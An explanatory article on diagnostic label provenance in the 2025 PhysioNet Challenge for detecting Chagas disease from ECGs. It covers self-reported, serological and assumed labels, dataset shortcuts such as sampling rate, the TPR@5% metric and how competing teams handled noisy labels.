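# Where Diagnostic Labels Come From in Medical AI Datasets, and the Shortcuts Models Learn From Them

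## Diagnostic labels, their sources and the Chagas heart-recording data

A diagnostic label marks a patient in a medical dataset as having or not having a disease. People who build medical AI need thousands of labels, because they usually train a program to recognise a disease by giving it recordings or images with the right answer for each. These labels come from different sources. A patient may have told a nurse about the disease, a laboratory may have found antibodies in the patient's blood, or a researcher may have marked everyone in a hospital negative because patients there were unlikely to have the disease. In the training data, each label appears only as a yes or a no beside a recording.

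Some of these labels are wrong, and even correct ones can cause problems. Patients with the same kind of label often share a hospital, a country or a model of machine, and a program can learn to recognise that instead of the disease. Both problems arise in the 2025 George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge, the 26th in an annual series of open competitions on physiological data. Teams had to identify people with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and the training data mixed all three kinds of label.

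### From patient to label

A Chagas label begins with whether a person carries the parasite. Someone makes a diagnosis by asking a question, testing blood or considering location, and someone else enters it into a database. A script later converts the entry into the format the training program needs. In the Challenge, the label is one line of a small text file. The competition's web page, PhysioNet's *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, shows an example file for a 68-year-old woman in CODE-15%, a Brazilian collection. The file contains the line "Chagas label: False".

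A patient in the competition's German collection has the same line. For the Brazilian woman, "False" means that her record holds no self-report of Chagas disease, while for the German patient it means only that the recording took place in Germany. *Label provenance*, the record of who decided a label, by what method and in which group of people, is easily lost. The *CODE-15%* data table, published by Ribeiro, Lima, Paixão and colleagues, has columns for six heart-rhythm and conduction findings but none for Chagas disease. The Challenge organisers supplied the Chagas labels in a separate file.

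A classifier is a program that takes a recording and returns a number between 0 and 1, which can be read loosely as the probability of disease. Training adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. In *Screening for Chagas disease from the electrocardiogram using a deep neural network*, Jidling, Gedon and colleagues (2023) measured the mismatch between outputs and labels with a common formula, binary cross-entropy. If the program returns *p*, the penalty is −log *p* for a positive label and −log(1 − *p*) for a negative one. For a positive record, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3.

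That formula does not include the patient's actual condition. If a woman carries the parasite but her label is negative, training penalises the classifier for correctly classifying her as infected. The classifier learns to use any feature of the recordings that helps predict the recorded label, whether it comes from the heart or from the machine.

### Three kinds of label

Checking whether a label is correct requires comparing it with something more reliable. The *reference standard* is the method doctors accept as the best available for deciding whether a patient has the disease. For long-standing Chagas infection, it is serology, which tests a blood sample for antibodies against the parasite. According to Jidling and colleagues, no single test is good enough, and confirmation requires at least two that use different methods.

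A *laboratory-confirmed label* is based on antibody testing and indicates whether the patient has antibodies. A *self-reported label* is based on what the patient says, so it is closer to a record of whether they were told they have Chagas disease. An *assumed label* is given to everyone in a group, without testing, because of where or when their recordings were made. It indicates whether the patient was recorded in a place where the disease is rare.

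An infected man who moved from Brazil to Germany and has never been tested for Chagas disease would report that he does not have it, because nobody has told him he does. A label based on self-report would therefore be negative, while one based on serology would be positive. A label based on the assumption that Chagas disease does not occur in Germany would also be negative. Each kind of label can be wrong in its own way, including those from antibody tests.

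Machine-learning researchers often sort labels into "weak" and "strong" by how much they trust them. PhysioNet classed the self-reported Brazilian labels as weak, and both the antibody results and the assumed German negatives as strong, although nobody had tested the German patients for Chagas disease. This is defensible as a judgement about correctness, because the infection is rare in Germany and nearly all of those negatives are probably true. But a correct label can still be unsafe to learn from, and the term "strong" doesn't account for that.

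### Chagas disease and the electrocardiogram

Chagas disease is an infection with *Trypanosoma cruzi*, a single-celled parasite that people in Latin America have mostly caught from the droppings of blood-sucking triatomine bugs. The World Health Organization fact sheet *Chagas disease (also known as American trypanosomiasis)* (2026) gives the number of infected people as about 8 million, while *Mortality From Chronic Chagas Cardiomyopathy in Brazil* gives 10.5 million for 2023. The first phase lasts about two months and usually causes no symptoms or only a nonspecific fever. The parasites then settle mainly in the muscle of the heart and gut, where they may do no noticeable harm for decades. One to three decades after infection, up to a third of patients have heart disorders, which can lead to heart failure or sudden death. Drugs cure the infection if patients get them early but work less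 well as the years pass, so patients benefit from being diagnosed during the silent phase, but few health systems find them then. Pedrosa (2026), in *Ataque da inteligência Artificial! A Crescente Importância da Doença de Chagas*, cites Pan American Health Organization estimates that about 70% of infected people do not know they are infected and that fewer than 1% of those at risk have been tested.

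An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The standard version lasts about ten seconds and has twelve "leads", each a voltage trace that shows the heart's activity from a different angle. The machine measures the voltage several hundred times a second, a figure called the sampling rate and given in hertz (Hz). At 400 Hz, ten seconds of twelve leads come to 48,000 numbers. ECGs are cheap, and many primary-care clinics in the affected countries already offer them. They are useful here because Chagas disease tends to damage the tissue that carries electrical impulses through the heart. In right bundle branch block, for instance, the impulse reaches the right lower chamber late, and the delay is visible on the trace. *Prevalence of atrial fibrillation and conduction abnormalities in Chagas disease* (Lima, Aguiar and colleagues, 2026),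 a review of 33 studies, found this block consistently more often in patients with Chagas disease than in people without it.

The label records infection, however, while an ECG shows heart damage. *Electrocardiographic abnormalities in Chagas disease in the general population*, a meta-analysis of studies from affected regions, estimates that 40.1% of infected people have an abnormal ECG. The proportion with heart disease varies between two of the Brazilian studies in the Challenge. Jidling and colleagues count 149 people with Chagas heart disease among the 348 infected people in REDS-II, and 46 among the 280 in ELSA-Brasil. A correct positive label therefore often belongs to a recording in which a cardiologist would see little or nothing wrong.

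### Disease signals and shortcuts

Right bundle branch block is a *disease signal*. Chagas infection causes it by damaging the heart, so it should accompany infection in any hospital and on any machine. However, it does not prove infection. The German collection described in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) includes 542 recordings with a complete right bundle branch block, presumably from other causes.

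A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the setting where the model will be used. Sampling rate is the clearest example in the Challenge. Every German training recording was sampled at 500 Hz and has a negative label, while the Brazilian training recordings were sampled at 400 Hz. The rule "500 Hz means no Chagas disease" is right for all 21,779 German recordings but would be useless in a Brazilian clinic with a 500 Hz machine. *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' full account of the competition, uses the term "side features" for such regional or dataset-specific characteristics.

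Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where the model will be used, so a feature that has nothing to do with the heart isn't necessarily one. For example, in the large database from which CODE-15% comes, patients who reported Chagas disease averaged 59 years of age and the others 52. Self-reporting alone probably doesn't explain this gap, because ELSA-Brasil, which tested its participants for antibodies, found a similar one, with 57 years for the infected and 52 for the rest. A model that uses age would therefore keep some of its advantage among Brazilian adults, so age is not a shortcut in that population.

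A shortcut works just as well on a random held-out part of the training data, so exposing it requires testing the model on recordings from a different source.

### The Challenge data

The organisers gathered about 378,600 ECGs from six sources. They published three sources for training and kept the other three hidden for validation (scoring during the competition) and the final test.

| Source | Use | Country | Years of recording | Label type | Sampling rate | Records | Positive |
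|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | Training | Brazil | 2010–2016 | Self-reported | 400 Hz | 335,621 | 1.92% |
| SaMi-Trop | Training | Brazil | 2011–2012 | Serology | 400 Hz | 1,631 | 100% |
| PTB-XL | Training | Germany | 1989–1996 | Assumed negative | 500 Hz | 21,779 | 0% |
| REDS-II | Hidden | Brazil | Study visits in 2008–2010 and 2018–2019 | Serology | 300 Hz | 1,979 | 53.48% |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | Hidden | Brazil | Not given | Serology | 300, 500, 600 or 1,000 Hz | 3,854 | 28.50% |
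| ELSA-Brasil | Hidden | Brazil | 2008–2010 | Serology | 300 Hz | 13,739 | 2.04% |

CODE-15% is a sample of patients from a public telehealth service that reads ECGs for clinics across the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. *Longitudinal study of patients with chronic Chagas cardiomyopathy in Brazil (SaMi-Trop project)* (Cardoso, Sabino and colleagues, 2016) describes SaMi-Trop, which was set up in the same state to follow people who already had Chagas heart disease. PTB-XL is a general ECG archive released by Germany's national metrology institute. Cardiologists annotated it for heart findings without considering Chagas disease. The machines sampled at 400 Hz, and the signals were later resampled to 500 Hz for the published files. Among the hidden sources, REDS-II began with blood donors and ELSA-Brasil with civil servants at universities and research institutes.

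CODE-15% supplies 93% of the training records. At 1.92% positive, it contributes roughly 6,400 positive recordings, against 1,631 from SaMi-Trop, so about one in five training positives is backed by an antibody result. The negative labels come from either self-report or geography, and none of the roughly 351,000 has a documented antibody test. Teams therefore trained mostly on labels without a documented antibody test, but were scored on hidden data in which every label, positive or negative, rests on serology. Two of the three training sources also contain only positives or only negatives.

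### Measuring performance, and the 5% rule

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 20 carry the parasite. Everyone has an ECG, but the clinic can afford only 50 antibody tests. A classifier scores all the ECGs, and the clinic tests the 50 people with the highest scores. Eight of them are infected and 42 are not, which leaves 12 infected people untested.

| Measure | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
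| Prevalence | Share of people who have the disease | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| Sensitivity, or true positive rate (TPR) | Share of infected people whom the classifier flags | 8 / 20 = 0.40 |
| Specificity | Share of uninfected people whom it does not flag | 938 / 980 = 0.957 |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are infected | 8 / 50 = 0.16 |
| AUC | Probability that a random infected person scores above a random uninfected one; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect | 14,700 / 19,600 pairs = 0.75 |
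| TPR@5% | Share of all infected people found among the 5% whom the classifier ranks highest | 8 / 20 = 0.40 |

The AUC figure assumes that the infected person has the higher score in 14,700 of the 19,600 (20 × 980) pairs of one infected and one uninfected person. Sensitivity and TPR@5% are equal because the clinic's cut-off is exactly the top 5%. All six measures depend on knowing which 20 people are infected, so wrong labels make them wrong.

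Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. In a group of 1,000 people, half of them infected, the same classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 200 infected people and about 21 uninfected ones. Its positive predictive value rises from 0.16 to 0.90.

Accuracy would be a poor way to score the competition, because a program that labels everyone in the town uninfected is right 98% of the time. AUC has a less obvious problem. Suppose a different classifier ranks 245 uninfected people first, then all 20 infected people, then everyone else. Each infected person ranks above 735 of the 980 uninfected people, so the AUC is again 0.75, but the clinic has only enough tests for the first 50 people and finds no infections.

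That is the case for TPR@5%. Reyna and colleagues chose 5% as an estimate of how much of the population Brazil's antibody testing could cover in many real situations, and treated the classifier as a way to decide who gets the tests. In their formulation, the people sent for testing must satisfy

prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) ≤ 0.05.

In the town, the left-hand side is 0.008 + 0.042 = 0.05, which equals the capacity. The scoring program ranks the records by the classifier's output and calculates the share of all positives that fall in the top 5%. Where tied scores cross the cut-off, it averages over every possible order of the tied records, so a classifier that gives every record the same score gets 0.05, the same as random ranking. The final ranking used the mean score across the three hidden test sources.

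The rule also limits the score when more than 5% of people are infected. Even a perfect classifier cannot then place them all in the top 5%, so its maximum score is 0.05 divided by the prevalence. REDS-II was originally 53.48% positive, which gives a maximum of about 0.09. The organisers reduced the prevalence in both REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 to roughly 2% by adding many slightly altered copies of the negative recordings. This raised the maximum score to 1 and matched the prevalence in ELSA-Brasil, so that recognising the source of a hidden record would no longer help predict its label.

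The copying made REDS-II test scores much noisier than the number of test records would suggest. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the organisers' account, reports that the test portion started as 560 recordings, half of them negative, and grew to 13,720, which means there were about 48 versions of each original negative. The top 5% has room for 686 records, so copies of 15 uninfected recordings that happened to resemble Chagas disease could fill it.

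## Self-reported labels

Most of the Challenge's training labels began as patients' answers to a question about their medical history. Clinics in the telehealth network behind CODE-15% send each ECG to a central reading centre with some clinical history, including any history of Chagas disease. Such answers are very easy to collect, so a database can hold hundreds of thousands of them, but patients can report only the diagnoses they know about.

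### From infection to a "yes" in the record

For an infected patient to be labeled positive, someone has to test her blood for the parasite and tell her the result. She has to remember it, and on the day of the ECG someone has to ask her about it and enter the answer. If any of these steps fails, the database labels her negative.

Many people infected with Chagas disease are never tested for it. *Chagas Disease*, a survey of Indigenous communities at the southern edge of the Argentine Chaco, found antibodies in 55 of 298 people, and only five of those 55 had ever been examined for the disease. Testing was also uncommon in *Knowledge, attitudes, behaviors, and serological status related to Chagas disease*, a study of Latin American migrants in six German cities, where 13 of the 163 people who answered the question said they had ever been tested. Jidling and colleagues write that most patients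 learn of the infection only once the disease is advanced and has begun to cause other problems.

Errors in what patients are told or remember are harder to observe, and they can also produce false positives. A patient whose mother had Chagas disease, or whose doctor once suspected it from an ECG, may report a diagnosis that no laboratory test confirmed.

Self-reported labels also depend on whether staff asked the patient. In CODE, the larger database from which CODE-15% comes, the alternative to a positive label is "not reported", which covers patients who said no and may also cover patients nobody asked. Stenhede and Ranjbar (2026), in *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms*, found 1,825 patients in CODE-15% with some ECGs labelled positive and others labelled negative. Chagas infection usually lasts for life, so nearly all of these patients must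 have at least one label that is wrong about whether they were infected. Each has at least one positive recording, so together they account for at least a quarter of the positive recordings in CODE-15%. Some probably learned of the infection between visits, and staff may have asked others at one visit but not at another.

### How often patients and blood tests agree

Macchiaverna, Enriquez and colleagues (2024), in *Human Trypanosoma cruzi infection in the Argentinean Chaco*, compared people's reports of earlier test results with new blood tests. They tested 1,337 residents of a rural municipality in northern Argentina, 24.8% of whom had antibodies to the parasite. Only 13.2% of the residents, about 176 people, reported an earlier test. The result they reported matched the new one in 82.4% of cases.

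That figure flatters the reports, because two sets of answers will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The survey's kappa was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.65), which the researchers call moderate. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases.

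Fifteen people reported a negative result but tested positive. The researchers had no access to the earlier tests, so they could not tell a misremembered result from a laboratory mistake or a later infection. Another 24 people reported a positive result but tested negative, and eight of these were children whom doctors had treated after a positive test. The researchers considered these eight probably cured and did not count them as disagreements. Counting them as disagreements would lower agreement to about 78%.

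Those eight children are hard to label because their report of a past infection and their current antibody test are both correct. A clinic deciding whom to send for an antibody test has no reason to find them, but a study of the heart damage the infection leaves behind might count them as cases. CODE-15% has a single yes or no for each recording, so its users can't tell a patient who was cured from one who reported the infection by mistake.

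The agreement figure also covers only people who reported an earlier test. A database like CODE-15% would label everyone else negative. About 332 people in the survey had antibodies, but subtracting the mismatches from the 176 reports leaves at most 137 who could have correctly reported a positive result. As labels, the reports would therefore have had a sensitivity of at most 41%, and possibly much less.

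Positive reports can be more reliable than that. SaMi-Trop recruited people who had reported Chagas disease when they had an ECG, and 1,910 of the 2,054 tested (93%) had antibodies. But *Left ventricular systolic dysfunction predicted by artificial intelligence using the electrocardiogram* lists an abnormal ECG among the entry criteria, and the researchers chose 21 municipalities where they expected many cases of Chagas heart disease. Both choices raise the share of reports that are true. A positive report from a patient with a normal ECG, in a town where the infection is rare, is probably less reliable, and Jidling and colleagues state that nobody has checked the CODE reports against serology. *Prevalence of Trypanosoma cruzi Infection among People Aged 15 to 89 Years*, a survey in Casanare, Colombia, found a much weaker link between earlier test results and infection. An earlier positive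 screening test raised the odds of a positive result only about fourfold. However, the participants were volunteers, many of them recruited by radio, and people with doubtful earlier results may have been more likely to volunteer.

### When errors leave the ranking intact

How much these errors matter depends on whom they affect. The simplest assumption is that they strike at random. Let *a* be the share of infected people with a negative label and *b* the share of uninfected people with a positive one, and suppose that both are the same for every kind of patient. Among patients whose ECG has features *x*, the positive labels come from infected people who reported the disease and from uninfected people who reported it wrongly:

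P(reported positive | x) = (1 − a) P(diseased | x) + b (1 − P(diseased | x))

= (1 − a − b) P(diseased | x) + b.

This is a straight line in P(diseased | x), and it slopes upwards as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1, so ranking ECGs by their chance of a positive label gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of infection. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.005, an ECG with a 50% chance of infection has a 30% chance of a positive label, and one with a 2% chance of infection has a 1.7% chance of a positive label.

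Training with binary cross-entropy pushes a classifier's output towards the share of positive labels among similar recordings. Given enough data, a classifier trained on labels with random errors would therefore output that share, which is not the probability of infection, but it would put the same people in its top 5% as one trained on perfect labels. A clinic that only needs to know whom to test first could still use it.

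Real training sets are finite, so the errors do make learning harder. At a prevalence of 2%, there are 49 uninfected people for every infected one, so even a small *b* produces many false positives. With the rates above, 29% of the positive labels belong to uninfected people, and the classifier needs more recordings to learn to tell the two groups apart.

### When errors depend on the patient

The order can change when *a* and *b* vary between patients. Suppose that 10% of young farm workers in a district carry the parasite, but only one in ten of those infected knows it. Among retired people in the town, 4% carry it and eight in ten of those know. If no uninfected person reports having the disease, 1% of the farm workers and 3.2% of the retired people are labeled positive. A classifier that fits these labels perfectly will rank the retired people higher, although the farm workers are two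 and a half times as likely to be infected. The clinic's few antibody tests then go mostly to retired people, most of whom would already know if they were infected.

A classifier trained on self-reported labels can learn to predict who has a diagnosis, rather than who has the disease, without being given anyone's age or occupation, since a neural network can estimate age quite well from an ECG alone. More data won't help, because it only makes the classifier better at predicting who has a diagnosis.

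There is some evidence that reporting in CODE depends on the patient in this way. Jidling and colleagues list the other illnesses of people with and without Chagas disease in CODE, where patients reported the infection, and in REDS-II and ELSA-Brasil, where researchers tested blood for it.

| Other illness | CODE: not reported / reported | REDS-II: no antibodies / antibodies | ELSA-Brasil: no antibodies / antibodies |
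|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 31.6% / 68.3% | 35.7% / 39.1% | 35.8% / 48.2% |
| Diabetes | 6.7% / 13.7% | 13.4% / 12.9% | 16.0% / 20.4% |
| Earlier heart attack | 0.9% / 4.1% | 3.2% / 3.7% | 1.8% / 3.2% |

The gap in hypertension is 37 percentage points in CODE, but only 12 in ELSA-Brasil and 3 in REDS-II, the two studies that tested everyone. If the infection itself accounted for the gap, it should be about the same size in all three. One explanation is that people who already see doctors for high blood pressure are more likely to get a Chagas test. Another is that the other illnesses in CODE are also self-reported, so a nurse who takes a careful history records both and a hurried nurse records neither. Under either explanation, the label partly measures how much attention the patient received. But the civil servants in ELSA-Brasil and the blood donors in REDS-II also differ from CODE's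 primary-care patients in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from reporting.

False reports also appear to follow a pattern. The 144 people in SaMi-Trop who reported having Chagas disease but had no antibodies were more likely than the confirmed patients to have hypertension (78% against 64%) and diabetes (22% against 10%). They may have heart trouble from other causes and have once heard someone mention Chagas disease. The group is small and includes only people with abnormal ECGs.

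People with a family history of a disease are also more likely to be tested for it. In *Primary care and community-based screening for Chagas disease in London, United Kingdom*, the 14 people with confirmed infection were more likely than those who screened negative to have an infected parent, sibling or child and to report an earlier test.

### What label error does to a measured AUC

Wrong labels in the test set also distort a classifier's score. Suppose a classifier has a true AUC of *A*, but its AUC is measured against self-reports. The calculation then compares a random person labelled positive with a random person labelled negative. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive labels that are right, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative labels that are right. Each label in the pair can be right or wrong, which gives four possible cases.

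| Person labelled positive | Person labelled negative | Probability of this pair | Chance that the positive label scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | Uninfected | PPV × NPV | A |
| Infected | Infected | PPV × (1 − NPV) | 0.5 |
| Uninfected | Uninfected | (1 − PPV) × NPV | 0.5 |
| Uninfected | Infected | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting 0.5 gives

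measured AUC − 0.5 = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5).

If 2% of 100,000 people are infected, and self-reports have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%, then 1,200 of the 2,000 infected people report the disease and 800 do not. Of the 98,000 uninfected people, 490 wrongly report it and 97,510 do not. PPV is 1,200 / 1,690, or about 0.71, and NPV is 97,510 / 98,310, or about 0.992. The multiplier, PPV + NPV − 1, is 0.70, so a classifier with a true AUC of 0.80 appears to have an AUC of 0.71. TPR@5% also drops, so a classifier that finds 40% of infected people in its top 5% appears to find about 30%.

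Repeating the calculation with other error rates, again with a prevalence of 2% and a true AUC of 0.80, shows which errors distort the measured AUC most.

| Sensitivity of reports | Specificity of reports | Positive labels per 100,000 | PPV | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,898 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 99.5% | 2,490 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 60% | 99.5% | 1,690 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
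| 50% | 99% | 1,980 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Missed infections barely affect the measured AUC here because the 800 infected people labeled negative are a tiny share of nearly 100,000 negatives, but a few hundred false reports change it substantially. The share of positive labels is not a reliable measure of their quality. In CODE-15%, 1.92% of records are positive, which would fit the row with a measured AUC of 0.78 about as well as the row with 0.65.

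The formula assumes that people who report the disease have the same spread of scores as those who do not, among both the infected and the uninfected. This assumption fails when people with visible heart damage are more likely to know their diagnosis, and the measured AUC can then be too high. Suppose 30% of infected people have heart disease, and the classifier separates them from uninfected people with an AUC of 0.90, but the AUC for other infected people is only 0.55. The true AUC is 0.66. If 80% of infected people with heart disease report the infection, only 20% of other infected people do, and nobody reports it falsely, most positive labels belong to people with heart disease and the measured AUC is about 0.77.

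These effects are hard to tell apart in Jidling and colleagues' results. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.80 on held-out recordings from CODE and SaMi-Trop, but only 0.68 on REDS-II and 0.59 on ELSA-Brasil. Random label error in the held-out set would have lowered the score there, so it cannot explain why that score was higher. The AUC rose to 0.82 on REDS-II and 0.77 on ELSA-Brasil when only patients with Chagas heart disease were counted as positive. A classifier that had learned from patients who found out through their symptoms would produce this pattern, but so would one trained on perfect labels, because silent infection leaves little to see on an ECG.

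### Soft labels and label smoothing in the Challenge

Several Challenge teams tried to account for their doubts about CODE-15% in training, usually with *soft labels*, numbers between 0 and 1 that replace a plain yes or no. The winning entry, described in *Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer-based ECG Foundation Model* (Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), set every positive label in CODE-15% to 0.8 and every negative one to 0.2. The team kept the labels at 1 for SaMi-Trop and 0 for the German recordings.

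With a soft label of 0.8, the penalty for an output *p* is −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*). It is lowest at *p* = 0.8, at 0.50, and rises to 0.93 at *p* = 0.99. With a hard label of 1, the penalty would keep falling as *p* approached 1. Because the soft label discourages extreme outputs, the classifier gains less by memorising individual records, including the mislabelled ones.

Soft labels do not correct the errors, however. If a share *q* of similar recordings carry a positive report, their average soft label is 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), or 0.2 + 0.6*q*. This is the same straight line as for random error, with *a* and *b* both equal to 0.2. Flipping one label in five at random would give the same average training penalty. The average soft label rises with *q*, so if older or sicker patients report more often, a classifier trained on soft labels will still learn that.

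The value of 0.2 for a negative report is also unrealistic as a probability. It would mean that a fifth of the people who reported nothing were infected, against about 0.8% in the worked example. The value of 0.8 for a positive report is plausible, given the 93% in SaMi-Trop's favourable group. Using soft labels for only one source also gives Brazilian negatives a target of 0.2 and German negatives a target of 0, so the classifier can lower its penalty by telling the two countries apart.

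The second-placed team, Nicolson, Lunelli and colleagues (*Transformer–xLSTM Ensembles for ECG-based Chagas Disease Detection*), used *label smoothing*, which moves every label a fixed distance towards 0.5. In the usual formula, a smoothing factor α turns a label *y* into (1 − α)*y* + α/2, so α = 0.2 turns labels of 1 and 0 into 0.9 and 0.1. The team applied a factor of 0.2 to CODE-15% only. They chose it by its score on an internal test set made up mainly of CODE-15% recordings, so they tested a remedy for errors in self-reported labels mainly against self-reported labels. Gains on that set carried over poorly to the hidden validation data, where their final combination of models beat a simpler one by 0.004, compared with about 0.02 on the internal set.

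Other teams used the information CODE-15% has on individual patients. Stenhede and Ranjbar gave each of the 1,825 patients with contradictory labels the average of that patient's labels, so one positive out of four ECGs became 0.25 on all four. This makes sense if the answers vary by accident, but if the patient was diagnosed before the last visit, the final "yes" was correct and averaging lowers its value.

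González Vázquez, Chou and Hong, in *Managing Label Uncertainty in the Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, also used the proportion of positive reports, and raised the labels of negative patients whose ECGs showed arrhythmias common in Chagas heart disease, up to a cap. Schots, Arends and colleagues similarly gave soft labels to ECGs with suggestive features in *Transfer Learning and Soft Labels Enable Robust ECG-Based Detection of Chagas Disease* (2025). This approach might recover some undiagnosed patients, but it also teaches the classifier that an abnormal ECG means Chagas disease, which is often false in older people. It does not help identify infected people whose ECGs look normal.

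| Team | Treatment of CODE-15% labels | Test score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Santvliet and colleagues | 0.8 and 0.2 for all | 0.323 | 1 |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Smoothing, factor 0.2, for all | 0.283 | 2 |
| González Vázquez and colleagues | Proportion of positive reports; higher values for negatives with suggestive arrhythmias | 0.280 | 3 |
| Stenhede and Ranjbar | Average for patients with contradictory labels | 0.269 | 5 |
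| Schots and colleagues | Soft labels for ECGs with suggestive features | 0.192 | 27 |

The high ranks of teams that used soft labels may have other causes. The teams in this table also differed in their networks, their pretraining data and how they balanced positives against negatives, and soft labels appear at rank 27 too. The winners raised their validation score from 0.395 to 0.445 between their initial and final submissions, but they changed several things, including adding artificial mains-electricity noise to the recordings. Measuring how much of the gain came from the labels would require training the same model twice and changing only the labels.

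The winners' lead also comes almost entirely from one test source, REDS-II, according to the organisers' scores that Reyna and colleagues report. The winners found about 131 of the 280 positive recordings there, and the second-placed team found about 100. On SaMi-Trop 3, the top two teams were almost level, at 0.376 and 0.375. On ELSA-Brasil, where 280 people had antibodies, the top three teams found 35, 33 and 36 of them among the 5% they ranked highest, while a random ranking would find 14.

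Reyna and colleagues attribute the low ELSA-Brasil scores to the study's largely asymptomatic participants, whose ECGs may show little sign of infection. Training on self-reports could also have contributed, since people without symptoms are the least likely to have reported the disease and been labeled positive in CODE-15%. Telling the two explanations apart would require a large training set of people with silent infections and antibody results, which the Challenge's public data do not include.

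## Laboratory-confirmed labels

An antibody test can detect an infection the patient doesn't know about, so it avoids the main weakness of self-reports. Both REDS-II and ELSA-Brasil tested everyone's blood, yet the winning entry in the Challenge found 47% of the infected people in REDS-II and only 12.5% of those in ELSA-Brasil. Test errors may explain part of this gap, but most of it probably comes from differences between the infected people in the two studies.

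### How the tests work

In the first weeks of a Chagas infection, a laboratory can find parasites in the blood. The immune system then reduces them to very low levels but rarely clears them, so laboratories test for antibodies against the parasite instead.

The most common method is the enzyme-linked immunosorbent assay (ELISA). A technician coats the wells of a plastic plate with proteins from the parasite and adds diluted serum, the liquid part of the patient's blood. Antibodies against the parasite stick to the proteins, and washing removes everything else. The technician then adds a second antibody, which binds to human antibodies and carries an enzyme, and finally a chemical that the enzyme turns into a coloured product. More antibody in the serum produces a deeper colour. Other methods detect the same antibodies differently. In indirect haemagglutination, for example, the antibodies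 make coated red blood cells clump together.

An ELISA reading is a number, so someone has to choose a cut-off for a positive result. A laboratory in Barcelona tested 774 samples from people at risk of Chagas disease, and 31 were positive on an automated antibody test. *Assessment of Alinity s Chagas® as a Primary Diagnostic Test* reports that 29 of the 31 had a signal at least six times the manufacturer's cut-off, and proposes that level as sufficient for diagnosis without a further test. Raising a cut-off reduces false positives but turns some weak true positives into negatives, so two laboratories that use different cut-offs can label the same blood sample differently.

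### Why guidelines ask for two tests

*A Systematic Review of High Quality Diagnostic Tests for Chagas Disease* (Afonso, Ebell and Tarleton, 2012) combined 18 studies of 61 antibody tests and found an overall sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 98%. Commercial kits did better, at 95% and 99%. The review covered only studies that enrolled people without knowing who was infected, and its sensitivity is lower than the 98% an earlier review reported for ELISA.

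Even a test with 98% sensitivity and specificity produces many wrong labels when few people are infected. The table shows the results when 100,000 people, 2% of them infected, take two such tests.

| Group | Infected | Uninfected | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Positive on one test | 1,960 | 1,960 | 50% |
| Positive on both tests | 1,921 | 39 | 98% |

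Each positive result multiplies the odds of infection by sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 1 to 1 after one positive result, and reach 49 to 1 after a second. Requiring two positives lowers sensitivity somewhat, missing 79 infected people compared with 40 for a single test.

The calculation assumes that errors on the two tests are independent. Antibodies against *Leishmania*, a related parasite also found in Brazil, can react in Chagas tests, so someone who has them may test positive on both. If half of the false positives on one test were also false positives on the other, 980 would remain instead of 39, and the positive predictive value would be 66%.

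The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) therefore suggests combining tests that detect different antibodies. Its *Guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of Chagas disease* (2019) call for two such tests to diagnose a patient with a suspected long-standing infection, plus a third if the results conflict. For surveys that estimate how common the infection is, the guidelines recommend a single ELISA or rapid test because it is easier to carry out.

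The studies in the Challenge differ in the same way. According to Jidling and colleagues, REDS-II and SaMi-Trop required two positive tests, but ELSA-Brasil, which was set up mainly to study non-communicable diseases, required only one. ELSA-Brasil has 280 positives among 13,739 people. A single test with a specificity of 98% would produce about 270 false positives, nearly as many as the study's positives. At 99% it would produce about 135, and at 99.9% about 13. The 98% case is unlikely, because the positives were on average five years older than the negatives, and a group made up almost entirely of false positives should be close to the negatives in age. But nobody can tell from the published labels how many of the 280 are wrong.

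Researchers often exclude people whose test results conflict or are inconclusive. In *Evaluation of Chagas TESA VirClia assay for chronic Trypanosoma cruzi infection diagnosis*, the researchers left 11 of 207 samples out of the accuracy calculation because the two reference tests gave conflicting or borderline results. Jidling and colleagues removed 22 people with an undefined result from SaMi-Trop and 12 with an inconclusive one from ELSA-Brasil. Afonso and colleagues warn that this practice inflates a test's apparent accuracy. It also leaves the dataset without the doubtful cases that clinics have to handle.

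### Infection without visible heart damage

Even two positive tests don't show whether the parasite has damaged the heart, and many infected people have a normal ECG. Because these normal recordings are correctly labelled positive, training penalises a classifier for giving them low scores. The classifier can reduce the penalty only by memorising the recordings or by using shortcuts, such as signs of the patient's age or of the machine, instead of heart damage.

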